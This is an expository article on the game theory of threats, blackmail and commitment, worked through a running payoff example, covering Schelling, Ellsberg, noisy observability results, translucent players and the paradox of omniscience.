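# Threats and Blackmail Between Agents Who Can Read Each Other's Intentions

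## Threats, bluffs and what it means to read an intention

A threat is a declared plan to harm someone unless they do what the speaker demands. Robbers, unions, firms in a price war and states with nuclear weapons all make threats. In the 1950s a few economists, including Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, began to treat all of these as one subject using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

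Their analysis starts from a target who cannot see into the threatener's mind and has to guess from words, reputation and circumstances whether the threatener would carry out the harm. Researchers in economics, philosophy, decision theory and computer science have since studied what happens to threats, blackmail and hard bargaining when one or both sides can see what the other intends. Seeing the threatener's intentions protects the target against bluffs, but a target who sees a settled plan to punish loses the best reason for refusing.

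### Threats, warnings and commitments

In *A Reorientation of Game Theory*, part of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) argued that a threat is distinctive because the speaker announces an act that he or she would plainly prefer not to perform if the occasion arose. Carrying out the threat would hurt the speaker as well as the target. If it would not hurt the speaker, Schelling preferred the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since she has every reason to call them. If she says she will shoot, she is making a threat. Schelling's earlier *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) had already distinguished messages that report the speaker's incentives from announcements of an act the speaker has no incentive to perform "either before the event or after".

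In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller draws the line between warnings and threats in a slightly different place. He says a warning gives the hearer information about the game already under way, while a threat tries to change the game. So a bystander can warn someone that a colleague will punch him for taking the last slice of pizza, but normally only the colleague can threaten to punch him for it.

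A threat is a bluff if the threatener would back down after a refusal, and sincere if they would carry it out despite the harm to themselves. The wording may be identical in both cases, so the target can't rely on it to tell them apart.

A commitment is anything that makes an agent act as announced even when the act has become against its interests. Schelling used the word broadly. A driver who approaches too fast to stop has removed the option of giving way. A ruler can give the power to punish to a sadist, who will enjoy using it. A threatener can arrange things so that backing down would make them look like a coward in public, which makes even a mutually damaging fight the better option. A program that others can inspect and that will run as written is another kind of commitment.

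### The running example and the critical risk

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a March 1959 lecture, reduces a threat to a small table of payoffs. The target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Ellsberg used "blackmail" for any coercion of this kind, and decision theorists have mostly kept that wide sense, although lawyers use the word more narrowly.

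The lecture opened with a bank robbery. In December 1958, a woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that her glass held acid and that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with cash. He gave her $3,420. The mathematician Bill Casselman retells the story in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* and assigns illustrative losses to the teller's outcomes: 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he pays, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid.

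The remaining examples use simpler numbers. If the target complies, it gives the threatener 10 units. If the target refuses and the threatener punishes it, the target loses 40 and the threatener loses 5. If the threatener lets the refusal go, both stay at 0.

| Target | Threatener | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Takes the payment | −10 | +10 |
| Refuses | Accepts the refusal | 0 | 0 |
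| Refuses | Punishes | −40 | −5 |

Let p be the target's estimate of the probability that punishment follows a refusal. The target loses 10 for certain by complying and 40 × p on average by refusing. These losses are equal when p = 10/40 = 0.25, so the target does better to comply if p is higher and to refuse if it is lower. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he defined it as the probability of an American nuclear attack that would leave Soviet leaders indifferent between waiting and striking first. With Casselman's numbers for the teller, the critical risk is 20/100, or one in five.

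So the teller only had to think the note had more than a one-in-five chance of being true. The threatener's own cost, the 5 units, matters only through p, because it affects whether the threatener would really punish.

Backward induction, the standard method for games played in turns, starts from the last move and works back. If the target has refused, the threatener can punish and end at −5, or do nothing and end at 0. Punishing will not bring in the 10 units, since the target has already made its choice, so a self-interested threatener does nothing. The target can work this out in advance, so it sets p at 0 and refuses. Knowing that, the threatener has no reason to make the demand. Ellsberg considered threats generally implausible for this reason, since carrying one out hurts the threatener and may even be irrational.

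A bigger punishment makes a threat more effective only if the target has some doubt that the threatener is self-interested. Raising the harm to the target from 40 to 400 lowers the critical risk to 0.025, but a target who is sure that the threatener is self-interested still puts p at 0.

Ellsberg listed four ways out for the threatener. Two of them change what the threatener will do: binding oneself irrevocably, and putting up a forfeit that one loses by backing down. The others work on the target's doubts, either by leaving it unsure what would be rational for the threatener or by the threatener's appearing irrational. (Hitler, in Ellsberg's view, did not merely appear so.)

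In the running example, the threatener could deposit a forfeit of 6 units with a third party, who keeps it if the threatener fails to punish a refusal. Backing down then yields −6 and punishing yields −5, so the threatener will punish. The target sees this, sets p at 1 and pays. The threatener collects 10 and gets the deposit back. A deposit of 4 would not make the threatener punish, because losing 4 is still better than losing 5. Schelling made the same point about penalties in general, arguing that one too small to change the final choice is simply a loss that the threatener would inflict on itself.

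Committing to a threat is still risky. The committed threatener gains 10 from each target who complies and loses 5 on each who refuses, so it gains overall only if fewer than two in three refuse.

### Three senses of reading a mind

People use "reading someone's thoughts" to describe at least three different abilities. The first is seeing a present intention, which is what the threatener now plans to do if the target refuses. The second is predicting the act, which doesn't require seeing into the threatener's mind but does require some idea of how often such predictions are wrong. The third is inspecting the procedure that will produce the act, such as a chain of command, a written policy or a program's source code.

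These give different answers because time passes between the threat and the refusal. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, but have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds "when the chips were down". In the running example, the threatener sincerely intends at noon to punish a refusal. The target refuses at one o'clock. Punishing would still cost the threatener 5 and can no longer prevent the refusal, so the threatener drops the plan.

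A target who saw only the noon intention would have put p near 1 and paid. An accurate predictor would have forecast no punishment and refused. Someone who inspected the procedure would have found a rule like "think again after any refusal" and could have drawn the same conclusion. Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent could even form the noon intention, knowing that one o'clock will come.

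Conversely, a bluffer with no plan to punish may lose his temper and punish anyway. There may also be no settled intention to read. Schelling imagined a buyer who declares himself firmly resolved not to pay more than a certain price, and asked whether the buyer really knows what he would do next if the tactic failed. If he doesn't, even perfect access to his intentions won't reveal what he will do, though a good predictor might still work it out.

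A target needs to know whether the threatener would punish a refusal, but a target who complies never finds out. As Schelling noted, the more certain the punishment is, the less likely it is that anyone will have to carry it out. A predictor that has mostly observed successful threateners may therefore have seen hardly any punishments, which leaves it little evidence about what would follow a refusal. By contrast, a threatener's rule for responding to refusals can be inspected even if no one ever refuses.

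The forecast's accuracy also matters, because a target with an unreliable forecast may still give in to a bluff. Suppose the target starts at even odds and its forecast errs 10% of the time in each direction. After a forecast of "no punishment", it should put p at 0.10 and can safely refuse. If the forecast errs 30% of the time, the same forecast leaves p at 0.30, which is still above 0.25, so the target should pay.

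Reading intentions also makes threats harder to distinguish from warnings. Schiller describes a speaker on a rope bridge who takes it as a plain fact that he will push off anyone who tries to cross, and says so, but leaves open whether this is a threat or a warning. Schelling had a partial answer. If the speaker commits first, the commitment changes his incentives, and the message that follows is in effect a warning. A target who can see the commitment directly doesn't even need the message. Schelling noted that being out of reach can protect a target, since a kidnapper cannot collect from relatives he cannot contact, but a target who cannot help seeing the threatener's commitments loses this protection.

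### One-way and two-way reading

Reading is one-way when only one party can see the other's intentions, and two-way when both can. In the simplest case, the target can always tell sincere threateners from bluffers, and the threateners cannot read the target's intentions.

Suppose that 30 in every 100 threateners are sincere. A target without insight faces a risk of 0.30, which is above the critical risk, so it pays all 100. A target with insight pays only the 30 sincere threateners, who would have been paid anyway, and the bluffers get nothing.

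Now suppose that only 20 in 100 threateners are sincere. A target without insight refuses everyone, is punished 20 times, and loses an average of 8 units per encounter. With insight, it pays the 20 sincere threateners and refuses the rest, so its average loss falls to 2. The sincere threateners also benefit, because they now collect 10 each instead of being refused and losing 5. If threateners can become sincere, by forfeits or otherwise, the target's insight gives them a reason to do so. If all 100 did, the target would lose 10 every time, more than the 8 it lost without insight.

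One-way reading can also favour the threatener. A threatener who can see which targets would refuse will threaten only the others, so targets benefit from being visibly determined to refuse. Schelling stressed that a target must show this determination before the threatener commits to the threat, because disbelief doesn't help once the commitment has been made.

When two agents can read each other's intentions, each one's plan may depend on what it sees of the other's, and it is no longer obvious who is responding to whom. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a page of research questions, reports an argument that the worse predictor can get the better result, because the better predictor can verify the other's commitments and has to respond to them.

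### Blackmail, trade and the disputed baseline

A shopkeeper, like a blackmailer, asks for money and withholds something from people who do not pay. The usual way to distinguish trade from blackmail is to compare each outcome with a baseline, the situation if the other party had made no demand or offer. Both sides of a trade end up better off than the baseline, while the target of blackmail ends up worse off whether it pays or refuses and suffers the threatened harm.

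Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, expresses this as conditions on the payoffs, which the running example meets with a baseline of 0 for both agents. Compliance gives the threatener its best outcome, +10, and leaves the target at −10, worse off than if the two had never met. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener at −5, which is worse than holding back or never starting. Slantchev, in the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, observes that someone who makes a threat bears a loss when it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise bears a loss when it succeeds. A seller has to hand over the goods after the deal, while a successful threatener has nothing to deliver.

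The baseline is hard to identify. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on decision theory, argued that it cannot be worked out from the payoffs alone. Once the target faces a demand, the world in which nobody made one is no longer available, and it is unclear why that world should be the baseline rather than some other unavailable one. Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests, only as a hypothesis, that "blackmail" is a name for the feeling that one should not cooperate, and that this feeling comes from reasoning people do not consciously follow.

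A commenter on the essay described a hard case in which a passer-by offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. This is a sale, and a good one, if the baseline is that the passer-by walks on, but it is extortion if the baseline is that the passer-by rescues the child for free, as anyone should. Similarly, moving the target's baseline from 0 to −40 in the running example turns the choice between −10 and −40 from a threat into an offer worth 30 units.

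Another commenter proposed asking what the other party would have done if it had thought you incapable of responding to incentives. By this test, a decent passer-by who asked for money to save the child was blackmailing you, because they would otherwise have saved the child for free, while the same request from someone who cared nothing for children was trade, because they would have walked on. The proposer admitted that the test rewards agents for making themselves crueller, since a threat from someone who would have done the harm anyway counts as an offer. Someone else raised a more basic objection, that an agent that cannot respond to incentives is not a well-defined thing to imagine.

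Lawyers and economists disagree in the same way about blackmail in the narrow sense, a demand for money to keep a secret. Walter Block and David Gordon, quoted by Econlib, regard it as an offer of commercial trade. In their view, the blackmailer is free to publish the secret and sells silence, whereas an extortionist threatens something illicit such as arson. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, likens blackmail to robbery because the blackmailer threatens to make the victim worse off unless the victim pays. Much of the disagreement is about whether the victim's baseline already includes the blackmailer's silence.

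Schelling requires that a threatener be worse off for carrying out the threat, which settles some of these cases. A blackmailer who could sell the secret to a newspaper for more than the victim will pay is giving a warning. The requirement does not settle hard bargaining, where one party holds out for a better share at the risk of no deal. In an example from Schelling, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Before the bet, he would have lost a good purchase by walking away from a price of $18,000, so his refusal to pay it had the structure of a threat. Yet a seller who loses the sale is no worse off than if the buyer had never shown up.

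Anyone who adopts the policy "never give in to threats" must first decide whether such cases count as threats. If their definition of a threat is too broad, they will refuse good trades, and if it is too narrow, a threatener can succeed by calling the demand an offer. The running example avoids this dispute only by stipulating that both parties get 0 if nobody makes a demand.

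## Game-theoretic models in which the target sees the threatener's plan

### What a readable mind is worth

With the baseline fixed at 0, the running example shows how much the target gains from seeing the threatener's plan, and when it loses by seeing it. Let s be the share of threateners who are sincere, and suppose the rest are bluffing. If a target that cannot tell them apart refuses, the threat is carried out with probability s. The target therefore pays everyone if 40 × s is more than 10 and otherwise refuses everyone, so its average loss is the smaller of 10 and 40 × s. A target that can tell them apart pays only the sincere ones, so its average loss is 10 × s. The table gives the results for the two shares already considered, 0.3 and 0.2.

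| Sincere share | Can the target read? | What the target does | Target's average loss | Sincere threatener's payoff | Bluffer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | Pays everyone | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.3 | Yes | Pays only the sincere | 3 | +10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | No | Refuses everyone | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Yes | Pays only the sincere | 2 | +10 | 0 |

One-way reading strengthens sincere threats but makes bluffs fail, because the target can see that the threatener will do nothing if refused. When s is 0.3, everything the target saves is money that bluffers used to collect. When s is 0.2, bluffers were already getting nothing, and the target saves 30 on each sincere threatener, who gains 15.

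The saving is greatest, at 7.5, when s equals the critical risk of 0.25. It disappears when nobody is sincere or everybody is.

The analysis so far holds s fixed. Suppose instead that a threatener can make itself sincere by paying a cost up front, whether or not the threat works. If the target cannot see the commitment, no threatener has a reason to make one, because a bluffer who makes the same threat gets the same response. If the target can see it, committing changes the threatener's payoff from 0 to 10 minus the cost, so every threatener who can commit for less than 10 will do so.

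Suppose 15 in 100 threateners are sincere by temperament and another 60 could easily commit to their threats. A target without insight refuses everyone and loses 0.15 × 40 = 6 on average. A target with insight meets 75 sincere threateners in every 100 and loses 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 on average. If the sincere share starts below 0.25, insight leaves the target worse off when it more than quadruples that share. If the share starts above 0.25, insight can't hurt, because the target would have paid everyone without it.

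The threateners respond this way only if they know that the target can read them. A target who reads them secretly keeps the saving and gives nobody a new reason to commit. But the calculation leaves out people who would not otherwise make threats and start once a visible commitment becomes worthwhile.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A threatener doesn't have to make punishment certain. In the running example, a sincere 30% chance of punishment is enough, because the target then loses 12 on average by refusing and only 10 by complying. Schelling derived the smallest chance that works as 1/(1 + X), where X is how much worse punishment is for the target than complying, divided by what the target would save by refusing and going unpunished. In the example, X is 30/10 = 3, so the minimum chance is 0.25, which equals the critical risk.

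A threatener has reason to threaten a chance of punishment rather than certain punishment because threats sometimes fail. The threatener may have misjudged the target, or the message may not have arrived. Suppose one target in five refuses whatever the threat. A threatener committed to certain punishment then averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and one committed to a 30% chance averages 7.7. The difference is small but grows with the cost of punishing. If punishing cost 100 instead of 5, the certain threat would average −12 and the 30% threat +2, so only the second would be worth making.

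This calculation assumes that the same people refuse however large the threatened risk is. Schelling compared this assumption to supposing that burglars either steal for money and are deterred by a moderate risk of prison, or steal for fun and cannot be deterred. If targets instead vary in how much risk it takes to frighten them, a smaller chance of punishment frightens fewer of them, so the smallest threat that works on a typical target may not be the best one.

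Some threats are dangerous before the target has had time to comply. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can only make the threat by beginning to carry it out, so he has to choose a speed whose risk he can tolerate until the hitchhiker understands.

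A threatener who says "I may punish you" can still choose whether to do so, so backward induction applies as before, and if the target refuses, the threatener will prefer not to punish. Schelling concluded that the uncertainty must come at least partly from outside the threatener's control, for instance from accident, third parties or faulty machinery. His main example was a limited war, which can turn into a general war that neither side decides to start.

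In that case, the target has to read the process that creates the risk as well as the threatener's intentions. It might see a sincere wish never to punish anyone and still face a 30% chance of disaster, because the risk comes from the situation and not from anyone's plan. Statements about the risk are little help, since, as Schelling noted, a government cannot raise the risk of war from 2% to 7% by announcing that it has done so. Experience also helps less than one might expect, since someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned little about whether it is safe.

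Reading a probability also takes more precision than spotting a bluff. If the target's estimate can be wrong by up to ten percentage points, a true risk of 30% may look like 20%, and the target will refuse. The threatener would need a true risk above 35% to be sure of payment.

In a nuclear crisis, a person often still makes the final choice about whether to escalate, so it is unclear how much is left to chance. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) studies an aggressor that cannot commit itself at all. Shavell and Spier had found that such an aggressor cannot extract payments by making a threat that would hurt it to carry out, even if the two sides deal with each other forever. Schwarz and Sonin added one option, an action that the victim can see and that leads to war with some small probability, like a shot fired over someone's head. In the running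 example, a step with a 2% chance of triggering the punishment lowers the threatener's expected payoff by only 0.1, and the threatener may accept that risk to get the payments to resume.

They found that with this option there can be an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in which the aggressor takes everything the victim would give to avoid war. For this to happen, the victim must believe the aggressor would take such steps, and the aggressor must be able to keep taking them. If a blackmailer can do harm only once, or a fixed number of times, the victim pays nothing.

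The threatener may not be free to choose the level of risk. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a case in which each side's conventional arms affect how long a war lasts, and so how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is. A target in that position would learn more about the risk from counting weapons than from knowing the other leader's intentions.

### Bagwell's theorem and the mixed-equilibrium reply

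The models so far assume that the target reads the threatener without error. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that commitment can lose all its value when the other side observes it with even slight noise.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through an example with two firms, a leader that chooses first and a follower. The payoffs are shown below, with the leader's first. The choices are easiest to think of as levels of output.

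| | Follower: low output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: high output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader prefers normal output whatever the follower does. The follower therefore also chooses normal output, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before choosing, the leader chooses high output and the follower's best response is low output. The leader then gets 5, so being able to commit gains it 1.

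Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the leader is certain to choose high output and the follower knows this, the follower will treat a report of "normal" as a mistake and choose low output anyway. But if the follower chooses low output whatever the report, the leader can switch to normal output and get 6. So high output can't be part of an equilibrium in which neither firm randomises. In the only such equilibrium, both firms choose normal output, the leader gets 4, and the follower ignores the report. The argument works for any amount of noise, however small.

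van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. They proved that games of the kind Bagwell analysed always have a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the formulas for a very similar game, and they also fit the payoffs above. If the report is wrong with probability ε, then:

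- the leader chooses high output with probability 1 − ε;
- the follower always chooses low output after a report of "high";
- after a report of "normal", the follower chooses low output with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

With 1% noise, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time, and the follower gives way after about 49% of "normal" reports. Because the leader occasionally chooses normal output, the follower has a reason to heed the report. A "normal" report is as likely to be correct as wrong, so the follower is indifferent between its two answers. The leader gets about 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Turocy computed all the equilibria at each level of accuracy and found that this one exists until accuracy falls to 75%. There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader hardly ever chooses high output.

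So commitment may keep nearly all its value or lose it, and researchers disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the high-commitment one. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found that theory unusual for rejecting an equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating in favour of one in which players are indifferent between some of their choices. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied players who adjust their behaviour over time and found that the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage remains a possible result under most forms of learning. In Huck and Müller's laboratory, experienced players ended up close to the high-commitment outcome.

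The reply also has mathematical limits. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended it to games with many leaders and followers, but only for generic payoffs, which have no special coincidences such as exact ties. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, describes a natural case where it fails. The leader must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price, and no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

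Commitment can lose its value when observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff, just as it can when observation is noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if observing lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't give up any payoff to check, so the leader has no reason to commit. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

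### From committed actions to conditional threats

Bagwell's leader commits to an action and performs it whatever the follower does, whereas a threatener commits only to a plan for punishing refusal and never has to act if the threat works. This makes conditional threats more stable in one respect. Even when the follower gives way, Bagwell's leader gets 5 from high output when it could have had 6 by cheating. A threatener whose target is going to pay gets 10 whether or not it secretly drops its plan to punish, so it has nothing to gain by dropping it. The forfeit in Ellsberg's list of techniques is similar, since a threatener gets the deposit back if the target pays.

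If committing has a cost that the threatener can't recover, Bagwell's argument applies again. Suppose commitment costs 1 unit and the target's reading is wrong 10% of the time. A target who is certain of the commitment will pay regardless of its reading, so the threatener can save the 1 unit by not committing. One equilibrium therefore has no commitments and no payments. In another, mixed equilibrium, the threatener commits 75% of the time. The target always pays when it reads "sincere" and pays about 87% of the time when it reads "bluff". The threatener averages 8.8, slightly less than the 9 it would get under perfect reading.

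Adolph and Wolfstetter added noise to the chain-store game, a well-known model of conditional threats. A monopolist faces possible competitors in a series of markets and wants each to believe that it will fight if they enter. Fighting is less profitable than sharing the market, so backward induction from the last market implies that the monopolist never fights and every competitor enters. Kreps and Wilson had shown in 1982 that a small chance of the monopolist being predisposed to fight is enough to keep competitors out until near the end of the series. Adolph and Wolfstetter replaced the predisposition with a choice. With a small probability, the monopolist can commit to a plan, and the competitors see a slightly noisy signal of that plan.

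The threat then fails, and every competitor enters without a fight. In equilibrium, competitors already know which plan a monopolist able to bind itself would choose, so they treat any signal of a different plan as an error. A monopolist that can't bind itself will announce the same plan, so competitors can't use the signal to learn which kind they are facing either. Because competitors ignore the signal, a binding plan to fight doesn't deter them.

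Two important assumptions are that the share of monopolists who can bind themselves is below the competitors' critical risk, and that the other monopolists can produce the same signal for free. The second assumption fits a target who reads announcements, but not one who can see, even imperfectly, whether a commitment exists, because a bluffer would then look different on average from a sincere threatener. Adolph and Wolfstetter also rule out randomised plans, and they accept that allowing them might bring back a second equilibrium, as it does in Bagwell's game.

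A conditional plan is also harder to observe than an action because observers may not see whether its condition was met. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) consider a defender who wants to be known for fighting back when attacked. Later opponents can see when it has fought, but not whether anyone had attacked it. If it has fought half the time, they may infer that it punishes attacks or that it fights at random, and if it fights at random, they gain nothing by holding back. Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient defender can still earn the reputation it wants if fighting harms it less after an attack than at other times, because no sensible defender would then fight at the wrong times. If fighting harms it more after an attack, and opponents think it is very probably self-interested, it does little better than it would if they were trying to hurt it.

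Schelling remarked that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies that stopping brings safety. A target who can see the threatener's plan therefore has to check what the threatener will do after compliance as well as after refusal. In the running example, if paying still leaves some chance of the 40-unit punishment, the target should pay only if refusing would raise that chance by more than 25 percentage points. If the target sees that the threatener will punish in either case, it will not pay.

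A target can also misjudge a threatener by having a slightly mistaken idea of what sincerity looks like. The standard theory of reputation holds that a patient player can profit from even a small initial suspicion that it is committed, as observers gradually learn from its behaviour. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, shows that a tiny error in what observers expect of a committed player can undo this. In his example, a firm that always provides high quality produces good results with probability p, but customers believe that a truly committed firm would produce them slightly more often. No real firm can do that, so over time the record always fits an ordinary firm better, and a patient firm gains nothing from the chance that it is committed. This holds however small the error is, provided the firm is patient enough. The direction of the error matters, because reputation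 survives if some version of commitment that customers consider possible fits what they see. By the same reasoning, a target who expects sincere threateners to appear a little more resolute than they ever do could take them all for bluffers, and keep refusing and being punished.

### Translucent players

In the models so far, one player has information about the other. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) instead models what a player expects to reveal about their own plan. Game theorists normally assume that if one player changes plans, the other players' plans stay the same, but a translucent player believes that others might detect the change and respond to it.

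Their opening example has two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and believes the decision will leak with probability ε. It also believes the other firm would sue if it learned of a plan to sue. Suing is a mistake whenever p × ε is greater than r. With a penalty of 20, a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of a leak, a firm that plans to sue gains 1 and expects to lose 2. Neither firm sues, although in the ordinary version of the game each would do better to sue whatever the other did.

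The same reasoning can give a threatener a reason to keep its plan. Suppose that one target in ten refuses no matter what. Keeping the plan to punish yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 on average. If the threatener secretly drops the plan, it avoids the loss from punishing, but it believes that the other targets will notice with probability ε and refuse. Dropping the plan then yields 9 × (1 − ε), so the threatener should keep it if it thinks the chance of being noticed is above about 5.6%. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses a similar probability of detection to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas, situations where each person does better by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is.

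Halpern and Pass also worked out which strategies remain reasonable if translucent players may hold any beliefs about how others would respond to a change of strategy. They rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative, and then repeat the test on the remaining strategies. This excludes very little in the running example. Planning to punish remains reasonable because it can bring the threatener 10, while planning to leave refusals unpunished may bring it 0. Refusing also remains reasonable because it may cost the target nothing, while paying always costs 10.

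These are also only beliefs. Halpern and Pass do not require that anyone would really notice a change of plan, so a threatener who wrongly thinks its face reveals its plan will behave as if it did. Fear of being noticed can deter a change of plan only while the target still has a decision to make. Halpern and Pass's framework has each player choose a complete plan once, so it assumes that the threatener will follow the plan after a refusal. If the threatener can reconsider at that point, punishing still lowers its payoff by 5, and a visible change of plan can no longer influence the target's decision.

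## Models in which each side reads the other and the order of commitment matters

### The paradox of omniscience

A translucent player can lose because the other side foresees its choice, but foreseeing the other side's choice can also be a disadvantage, because the player can then only choose the best response to it. The usual example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. In the table, 4 is a driver's best outcome and 1 the worst, and the first number in each pair is the outcome for a driver who can foresee the other's choice.

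| | Other driver swerves | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseer swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Foreseer drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver is going to swerve, the foreseer will drive on, and the other driver gets 2. If the other driver is going to drive on, the foreseer will swerve, since swerving yields 2 and crashing yields 1. The other driver can work this out without foresight, and so drives on and gets 4. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983). He gives it a chapter in *Superior Beings* (second edition, 2007), his book about how an all-knowing or all-powerful being would fare in games against ordinary people.

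The foreseer is at a disadvantage only if the other driver knows about the foresight. A driver who doesn't know may swerve out of caution, and the foreseer will see that coming and drive on for a payoff of 4. The other driver must also be able to commit to driving on. Finally, the foreseer must still be free to swerve, because a foreseer who had already thrown away the steering wheel in full view of the other driver would win.

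Foresight is an advantage in many games. In chess, for example, an opponent who knows all your moves can counter any plan (Gizmodo, *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken*). There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found the paradox in six of them, including Chicken. In two more, the player with foresight does worse than the other player, and both players miss an outcome they would prefer.

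*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same result for an agent facing a predictor. The agent reasons that the predictor will cooperate if it foresees defection and defect if it foresees cooperation, so the agent defects and the predictor cooperates. A commenter pointed out that this can't be a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated, so the predictor would answer defection with defection. The game described is Chicken, in which the best response to defection is to cooperate.

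Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules. In his theory of moves, the opening choices only set a starting point, and the players can then take turns changing their choices, looking several steps ahead. Suppose both drivers start by swerving, at (3, 3). If the foreseer switches to driving on, the other driver can do the same, which puts them on course for a crash. The foreseer would then have to back down and end with 2, so the foreseer stays at (3, 3). The other driver stays for the same reason. These rules suit states in a stand-off, which can approach a disaster and retreat, better than they suit two cars. Brams also found a second paradox in another group of games, where the extra moves may not help.

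The philosopher Jeff Jordan, in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses once. He and Brams seem to disagree more about whether allowing further moves resolves the paradox than about who wins in the table. Jordan adds that other divine properties are also handicaps in such games. He argues that omniscience does have one benefit: it protects a player from the "paradox of altruism", in which players who each try to do the best for the others all end up worse off.

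### The baron and the countess

The foreseer in Chicken loses because it responds freely to what the other driver does. If it could fix a rule for responding and show that rule to the other driver in advance, it would have the advantage. Armstrong applies this to blackmail in *The Blackmail Equation*, his version of a model by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron demands 10 units from her to keep quiet. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. The baron's payoff is listed first.

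| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

The countess can only pay or refuse. The baron acts after her, so he can choose among four rules for responding.

| Baron's rule | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |
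| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Refuse | −100, −100 |

The baron compares the rules by assuming that the countess will know which one he adopts and choose her best response. Only blackmail brings him any money, so he adopts it and she pays. Revealing anything would harm him too, but this doesn't matter because he never has to do it. Armstrong notes that the baron could add a promise to burn down his palace and sell his children into slavery, as long as he could commit to it.

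As in the running example, committing is worthwhile only if few enough targets refuse. With these payoffs, the baron would do better not to try if more than one countess in eleven refused.

Suppose the countess fixes her rule first, and the baron can see that she will refuse whatever he does. Blackmail and blabbermouth would each bring him −100, and the other two rules would bring him 0, so he keeps quiet and she keeps her 10 units. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "threat-ignorer" for a person who has this rule as a character trait and openly ignores all threats. Each side therefore wins if it commits first and the other sees the commitment. If he commits to blackmail and she commits to refusing, and neither sees the other's commitment in time, both lose 100.

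One commenter on Armstrong's essay added that if all commitments are public, the baron will not threaten a countess who has already committed to refusing, so his threat shows that she had not.

Armstrong, following Yudkowsky, says that the baron has a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron chooses his rule by working out how the countess would respond to each one, while she treats his rule as a fact she can't influence. They can't both have this position over each other, but a third person could have it over the baron. The countess's brother, an archduke, could promise to shoot the baron if he adopts either blackmail or blabbermouth, and to leave him alone otherwise. If the baron has to take that as fixed, he chooses one of the two harmless rules.

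### Why "first" becomes unclear

If the baron writes a letter on Monday and the countess burns her chequebook on Tuesday, the baron clearly committed first, but the order is less clear if each can work through the other's reasoning before either acts.

Suppose the baron and the countess are computer programs that have exchanged source code. The baron's program runs hers to see how she would respond to each rule, while hers runs his to find out which rule he will choose, so each may wait for the other forever. In the programs Armstrong sketches, the baron's program avoids this by giving hers a rule to respond to, and hers treats his rule as fixed once she knows it. He concedes that the programs are incomplete and could loop forever against other opponents.

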